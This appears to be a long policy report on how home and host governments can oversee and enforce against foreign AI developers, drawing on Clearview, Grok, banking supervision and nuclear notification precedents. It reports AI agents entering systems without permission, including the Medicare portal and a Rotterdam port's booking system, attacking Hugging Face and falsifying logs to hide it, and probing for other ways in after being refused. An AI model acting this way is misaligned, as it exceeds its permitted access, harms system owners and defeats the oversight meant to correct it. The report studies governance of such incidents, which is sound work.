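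Clearview said it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It is probably right that the decision can't be enforced in practice. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that award money to a private party, but they generally won't collect another government's fines. If a company has no bank account or customers in Europe, a regulator there has nothing to seize.

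Other countries had similar trouble. Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and more than three years passed before an appeal tribunal ruled that British data protection law covered what the company did. Australia's privacy regulator ordered the company in 2021 to stop collecting Australians' images, then announced in 2024 that it would devote no more resources to pursuing Clearview.

OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to fine because they want European customers. OpenAI supplies its European users through an Irish subsidiary, so it has staff and revenue in the EU. Regulators are more likely to face the Clearview problem with a developer that publishes its weights for free, or with a small firm whose only connection to a country is the damage its agent did there.

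The Dutch regulator also said in 2024 that it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. That could matter even if the company stays out of Europe, because its directors may want to travel there.

### Blocking a service: Grok in January 2026

Authorities can block a system without its developer's cooperation, so a block should be faster than a fine. The best recent test involved people misusing an AI tool rather than an agent acting on its own, but the developer was also foreign. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy to alter any posted photograph with Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children.

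The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or roughly 270,000 a day. About 23,000 of the 3 million appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day.

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January. Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines within the next week. The first block came 12 days after the start of the campaign group's count, by which time Grok had made all of the estimated 3 million images. That was still quick compared with the 97 days that passed before the Australian public heard about the Medicare breach. The images were public, so governments didn't have to wait for the developer to tell them what was happening.

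X limited image generation on its platform to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. All three countries had restored access by 1 February. It's hard to say how much the blocks contributed, because Britain, the EU and California were putting pressure on the company at the same time. The changes worked less well than the company suggested. When Reuters journalists tested Grok later in January, it still produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests, even when they said the person in the picture had not consented.

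The formal legal steps took longer. Britain's Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The EU has since added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the ban takes effect in December 2026, about 11 months after the affair.

Users could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Indonesia could stop most people there from using Grok, but not someone in Texas from using it on a photograph of an Indonesian woman. An AI agent that acts from abroad creates the same difficulty. If the Netherlands had blocked the California developer's website, Dutch customers would have lost the service, but a test agent on a server in California could still have reached the port. To keep that agent out,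 the port would have to know the developer's own internet addresses and refuse traffic from them.

### Prosecution and the problem of intent

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to data that an access control system protects. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The offence covers people who act abroad if a result of their conduct occurs in Australia, but prosecutors need the Attorney-General's consent to charge a foreigner who acted entirely overseas. On paper, the law could apply to someone who started an agent in San Francisco.

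Intent is a bigger obstacle. The prosecution must prove that a person intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a person under the Code, and nothing public suggests that the OpenAI staff who set up the June evaluation knew their agent would break into the Medicare portal. Carelessness, or even recklessly ignoring the risk, would not be enough, because this offence requires knowledge.

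Companies can commit the offence too. Prosecutors may attribute intent to a company if its board or a senior manager authorised or permitted the offence, or if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated it. Intent becomes easier to argue after a first break-in. If a developer knows that its agents attack websites when their usual tools fail, and runs them again with the same internet access, a prosecutor could argue that the company tolerates break-ins. She would still have to persuade a court that tolerating a risk amounts to intending the access. Most of her evidence would be in emails and chat messages in California. Australia could ask the United States to extradite a manager, but not the company.

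Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct by a model, which would probably not require proof of intent. Since 2024 it has had a similar offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. If Australia copied that design, a trial over an AI agent would be about whether the developer's permissions, monitoring and halts were adequate. The developer would have to prove that they were, which seems fair because it has the logs.

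A court would find it hard to say what "adequate" means for AI agents. OpenAI changed its own rules on internet access several times between July and November 2026, so a court in 2029 would have to decide what a careful developer should have done in one particular month. A published standard for testing agents would help both sides in such a case.

Until a law like this exists, prosecutors may be tempted to charge whoever is within their jurisdiction. In the freight case, that would be a manager in Rotterdam who asked for earlier ships and knew less than anyone at the developer about how the agent might behave.

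### Could enforcement drive services away or provoke retaliation?

Foreign companies sometimes withdraw a service. In 2023 Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay publishers for news, and Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there, apparently because it preferred losing news to paying for it. When Italy acted against ChatGPT the same year, OpenAI blocked Italian users but restored access after about four weeks, having changed its privacy information and age checks. Those changes were a small burden compared with losing the Italian market.

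If a developer leaves a country, people there lose a useful product and the authorities lose most of their influence over the company, but its agents can still reach the country's websites. So a host authority gains more from a believable threat to restrict a service than from restricting it, and small countries can't make that threat very convincingly alone.

Trade retaliation is also a serious risk. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. The EU has not backed down in the Google case so far. In September etailment, which put the fines at €890 million, reported that Google had changed its search results to stop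 favouring its own services.

These examples suggest that the objection is strongest against large fines and long blocks, and much weaker against a requirement to notify victims and answer questions. Such a requirement is a small burden on a developer, and an American government would find it hard to call it protectionism when several American states are investigating too, as Virkkunen pointed out in Lisbon. It would also have helped Australia most in the Medicare case.

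## What can the home government do, and how can governments share oversight?

An American authority can demand answers from a California developer, while a host authority usually has to ask for them. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic information demands that each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). If a company ignores such a demand, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it, and that court has authority over the company's directors, engineers, servers and bank accounts.

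The home government's weakness is political, because people in Rotterdam and Canberra don't vote in American elections, while the developer employs people and pays taxes in the country that supervises it. In October a White House task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), an Anthropic test model prompted this by submitting visa applications to the American State Department. The Medicare breach had been public for more than two weeks by then. This is only one case, and the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, hadn't led to such a demand in July either.

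The FTC's inquiry is about harm to consumers. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the inquiry will probably look at harm from rogue AI systems, and that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By 4 November the agency had announced no action against either company. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, treats AI systems as tools, so he would hold companies liable for what their products do. This would prevent a developer from blaming its agent, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent is given a harmless instruction and chooses a harmful way to carry it out, as in the freight case.

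### Can foreign victims use American law?

American law lets foreign victims sue, but it helps them little when nobody told the agent to break in. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communication, and victims who lose at least $5,000 in a year can claim damages. But they must show that someone intentionally gained access without permission. The Act also rules out claims for negligently designed software, which is close to the claim the port operator in Rotterdam would want to make.

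The port operator could sue for ordinary negligence in California instead, but the judge might send the case elsewhere. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the families of Norwegian and Swedish patients sued the Californian company that made the patients' artificial heart valves. California's Supreme Court upheld a decision to put the cases on hold so that the families could sue in Scandinavia.

The FTC has clearer powers to act for foreigners. Since 2006 its statute has let it act against unfair or deceptive conduct that takes place largely in the United States, even if the victims are abroad, and gather evidence for foreign agencies. Those powers expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews them. The FTC would still have to show harm to consumers, which is difficult when an agent has broken into a government statistics portal.

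Host authorities can also ask an American federal court to order documents or testimony for a foreign proceeding, though the court may refuse. An agreement with the United States lets Australian police request data directly from American technology companies. It covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which excludes the Australian offence of unauthorised access because its maximum is two years.

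### What the state laws require inside the company

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal governance, outside assessors and the risks of the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use.

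SB 53 also protects staff who report serious dangers. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter. An engineer who had seen the agents' message board in May could have used such a channel to report it without going through her manager, but only if she had recognised the danger as catastrophic.

California's law doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely and adds a specialist office with which developers must register. Illinois's SB 315 seems to be the only one of the three that requires an independent audit.

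These duties apply to internal deployment, where most of the 2026 incidents happened, so they avoid much of the European dispute over models in testing. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't specify where the victims must be, so deaths in Rotterdam would count. But the law's high threshold for catastrophe excludes ordinary break-ins, and it doesn't require any of the summaries to be sent to a foreign government. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, a small fraction of what the EU can impose.

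### The White House accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI.) Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, asks each company for four layers of control:

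- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure problems get fixed

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Trump called it corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI already had monitors, safety staff and an independent committee when its agent entered the Medicare portal, so for OpenAI the accord would mainly add the auditor. The accord's four layers also don't include notifying victims.

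The signatories' promises could still have some legal force. The FTC has long treated a company's breach of a public promise, such as one in its privacy policy, as a deceptive practice. If a developer tells its customers that an independent auditor checks its controls and this is untrue, the agency could make the same argument.

In October the administration took a firmer line on incident reporting. The new Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, described reporting as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. It did not say how it would check compliance and set no sanctions, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group warned companies against "delayed notification" and that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary,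 will build an early warning system. The group discussed no new laws at its first official meeting, on 15 October. A report on what the government should do is due by about mid-February 2027.

### The argument over binding rules

Opponents of binding rules worry most about China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal*, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). On this view, if a rule held back an American model, a dangerous model would still be built, but a Chinese developer would be more likely to build it first, under rules that Washington can't influence.

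Trump adds that the Department of Justice and other agencies can already "rein things in if we have to". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance would also rather work with the companies than regulate them. A practical argument against regulation is that detailed rules go out of date. A law passed in July 2026 on how test agents may connect to the internet might have locked in an arrangement that OpenAI abandoned by November.

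Supporters can answer that existing law mostly acts after the harm, and only if someone discovers it. Voluntary reporting depends on the developer's judgement of what matters, and OpenAI's staff judged the Medicare breach a technical matter. Voluntary reporting can also put a careful company at a disadvantage, as happened to careful brokers before the SEC's market access rule.

LBC reports that executives of OpenAI and Anthropic are among those pressing for tighter regulation. Their support doesn't prove the rules would be good, because large companies can afford compliance costs that smaller rivals can't.

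The competition argument is a serious objection to rules that would delay training or release. Requiring developers to keep logs and phone the victim would not make an American developer lose its lead over China, so the argument is very weak against those duties. According to the accord itself, turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology evolves.

### How China supervises services for foreign markets

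China regulates AI services closely at home, but its main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to that public, so they would largely not apply to a Chinese developer that sold an agent only to customers abroad.

Other Chinese rules still apply to the company. Operators of networks in China must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, in some cases within an hour. Under rules from 2021, they may not give details of an unpublished flaw in a network product to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. If a Chinese AI agent used such a flaw to enter the port's booking system, the agent's developer could warn the software's supplier but might break the law by explaining the flaw to the port or the Dutch police.

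So in both countries, home authorities may learn of incidents that host authorities don't hear about. China has stronger powers to demand reports and a legal reason to withhold some of them from foreigners. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and neither they nor the Chinese government can halt the copies that run abroad.

### How banking supervisors divided the work

Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem since 1974, when German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt in Cologne at the end of the German business day. Other banks had already paid it Deutschmarks and were still waiting for dollars in New York. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten leading economies then set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its first agreement, the 1975 Concordat, established that no foreign bank office should escape supervision and that home and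 host authorities shared the responsibility.

The collapse of Italy's Banco Ambrosiano in 1982 exposed a gap in the Concordat. The bank's Luxembourg subsidiary was a holding company, not a bank, and neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for it. The committee revised the Concordat in 1983 and asked home authorities to supervise a bank's worldwide business as a whole. A branch is legally part of the parent bank, while a subsidiary is a separate company that the parent owns. The table shows how the 1983 version divided two main tasks.

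| Question for supervisors | Foreign branch | Foreign subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Can it absorb its losses? | Mainly the home authority | Home and host authorities jointly |
| Can it pay what is due today? | Mainly the host authority | Mainly the host authority |

A host that thought the home authority was doing its job badly could restrict or forbid the bank's local business. But the Concordat was a set of recommendations, and it assumed that every bank had a real home country.

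### How BCCI escaped its supervisors

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had no home supervisor able to oversee the whole group. The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded it in 1972, and it spread to about 70 countries. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were in Luxembourg, the other main bank was in the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked largely from London. Luxembourg's supervisor was formally the home authority, but almost all of the business was elsewhere and Luxembourg's law gave the supervisor no power over a holding company. Until 1987 different accounting firms audited the two main banks, so neither firm saw the whole group. BCCI used this structure to hide huge losses and fictitious loans.

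The Bank of England supervised BCCI's British branches and relied on Luxembourg to supervise the group as a whole. In the late 1980s several countries' supervisors formed a "college", a group that met to share what they knew about BCCI, but none of them took charge of the whole bank. BCCI was indicted in the United States in 1988 for laundering drug money, but it stayed in business. In March 1991 the Bank of England finally used its legal powers to order a report from the auditors, who described fraud on a very large scale. Authorities in several countries closed BCCI on 5 July 1991. Lord Justice Bingham's official inquiry in 1992 criticised the Bank of England for failing to act on earlier signs.

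The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with four minimum standards. A capable home authority must supervise each international banking group as a whole. The home and host authorities must both consent before a bank opens an office abroad. The home authority must be able to get information from that office. If any of these three conditions is not met, the host may impose restrictions or refuse the bank entry. American law had moved in the same direction in 1991, and the EU later required a bank to have its head office in the country where it was registered.

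After the financial crisis of 2008, governments set up supervisory colleges for the largest international banks, usually with the home authority in the chair. Colleges help authorities share information, but they can't make up for a weak home authority. Iceland was responsible for the British and Dutch branches of its bank Landsbanki, which failed in October 2008. Iceland couldn't cover the losses, so Britain and the Netherlands compensated hundreds of thousands of savers themselves.

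For AI, a similar division would make the home authority responsible for training, testing, internal deployment and logs, and the host responsible for local uses. Applied to AI, the 1992 standards would let a host refuse a developer whose home country didn't supervise it properly. Even the United States would struggle to meet that test, because no federal agency supervises AI developers the way the Federal Reserve supervises banks. The comparison with banking is weaker for agents in testing, because a host can refuse a bank permission to open a branch in Rotterdam but has no such chance to refuse an agent that breaks into the port's systems from a server in California.

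### The nuclear notification convention

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers harm that crosses a border without anyone applying for a licence. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government confirmed an accident that evening. States adopted the convention that September, and it took effect a month later.

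A state must give notice when an accident at a facility within its jurisdiction, including a privately operated one, releases or is likely to release radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety. It must tell the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, what happened, when and exactly where. Details such as the cause and the likely spread can follow. Each party also names a contact point, and the agency keeps one staffed at all times.

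Three features of the convention would suit AI well: the duty to notify falls on the home state, probable harm is enough to trigger it, and the first message can be incomplete. But the convention contains no penalties, and it lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

Its record is mixed. Japan reported on the Fukushima accident in 2011 through the International Atomic Energy Agency, but South Korea complained that it had no warning before the operator released contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its plant there was the source, and no state has accepted responsibility.

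A radiation leak sets off detectors in any country it reaches, but an AI agent's break-in may leave no sign that its victim recognises. A state that kept quiet about an AI incident would therefore be less likely to be caught than one that hid a radiation leak. A convention for AI would need a way to check on the home state, such as giving foreign inspectors access to developers' logs.

### The channels that exist for AI

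In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date and didn't specify which incidents qualify or what each side must tell the other. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

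Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump told a wider meeting of Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI.

Specialists disagree about which incidents the channel should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules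 requiring their companies to report incidents, because a government can't share information it doesn't have.

A separate network of government AI institutes has existed since 2024. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Australia, but not China. The members compare methods for testing models and have run joint tests, some on agents. The network has no power to demand reports from developers and doesn't serve as an emergency hotline. Australia's institute didn't hear about the Medicare breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

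Some governments have therefore dealt directly with the companies. Anthropic's agreement with Singapore covers exchanges on evaluating models, testing standards and incident response, The Straits Times reported in October. OpenAI is working with Australia on recommendations for formal reporting procedures. Such agreements can fill a gap quickly, but a small country has to negotiate one with each developer, and the developer may be able to withdraw.

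### The Medicare case, hour by hour

Governments could combine the nuclear convention's duty to notify at once with the banking rule that the home authority must be able to get information. Suppose each country has one contact point, staffed day and night, and a developer must phone both the home and host contact points once it reasonably suspects a break-in. In this example, the duty to phone begins when OpenAI's security team records the incident, on 12 August at the latest.

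| Time after the record | Under the joint arrangement | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | OpenAI phones the Australian and American contact points; the American one orders it to keep all logs | OpenAI emailed a public mailbox after 29 days |
| 2 hours | The Australian Cyber Security Centre phones the operations centre at Services Australia | Staff first saw the email after 30 days |
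| 4 hours | Services Australia closes the portal and saves its own logs | Staff were strengthening the system's security after 33 days |
| 6 hours | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute receive a first warning | They heard after 38 days |
| 24 hours | OpenAI's engineers brief Australian analysts | The decisive briefing took place after 41 days |
| 36 hours | The agency confirms the flaw | It did so after 34 days |
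| 48 hours | The American contact point asks other developers to search their logs for the same portal | No equivalent is publicly known |

The early steps are realistic. According to Information Age, Services Australia already had a 24-hour security operations centre, and its analysts kept checking the flaw overnight once they had started. Nobody had called them. The order to keep logs is the least certain step, because no American agency has a clear legal duty to issue one on Australia's behalf.

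The Prime Minister's office would have learned of the intrusion about 38 days sooner. But the agent had entered the portal 54 days before OpenAI's record, so the total delay would have fallen only from 92 days to 54. An agreement between governments can shorten those 54 days only if it also makes developers look for incidents. If a monitor had flagged the agent at 4.30 a.m. on 19 June, the same sequence would have closed the portal by 8.30 that morning. That would have been too late to stop the intrusion but about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

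### Secrecy, rivalry and unequal access to models

In the sketch, OpenAI tells two governments about an open flaw in a government server. Intelligence agencies collect such flaws, and both governments' contact points might be closely connected to one of these agencies. Australia's cyber centre is part of its signals intelligence agency, and the chair of the American task force is the Director of National Intelligence. OpenAI could give the technical details only to the affected agency, but the American contact point would need to know more than the victim's name to ask other developers about the same portal. Triolo thinks the durability of the US-China channel depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

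A late warning is mostly an embarrassment between allies, but between rivals it could make an accident look like an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that an agent inside the other's infrastructure wasn't there on purpose. According to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A Chinese official who found falsified logs on a power company's server would have good reason to suspect American spies, and a call from Washington might not change his mind.

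An early call would still help, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it within the hour and offer the developer's logs. Spies could, however, abuse the channel by describing a failed operation as an accident. Each side would need some independent evidence, but rivals are the least likely to let each other's inspectors into their AI companies. Agreements among allies could develop much faster, as the banking rules did among countries that already trusted each other's central banks.

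Governments also differ in what they can find out for themselves. The United States and Britain have arrangements to test some models before release. Singapore's agreement with Anthropic gives it no priority access to unreleased models, though its organisations can apply to use released models to test their own security. A country without early access has to rely on someone else's account of how an agent is likely to behave.

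Countries that test models early could share their results with other countries, along with the settings that make a model dangerous. Developers may object that this would spread trade secrets, and a government may not want to reveal what its best domestic model can do against foreign systems. Even a short warning would help. If British testers found that a new model tended to look for another way into a system after being refused access, Services Australia could check its portal for other ways in without seeing the model.
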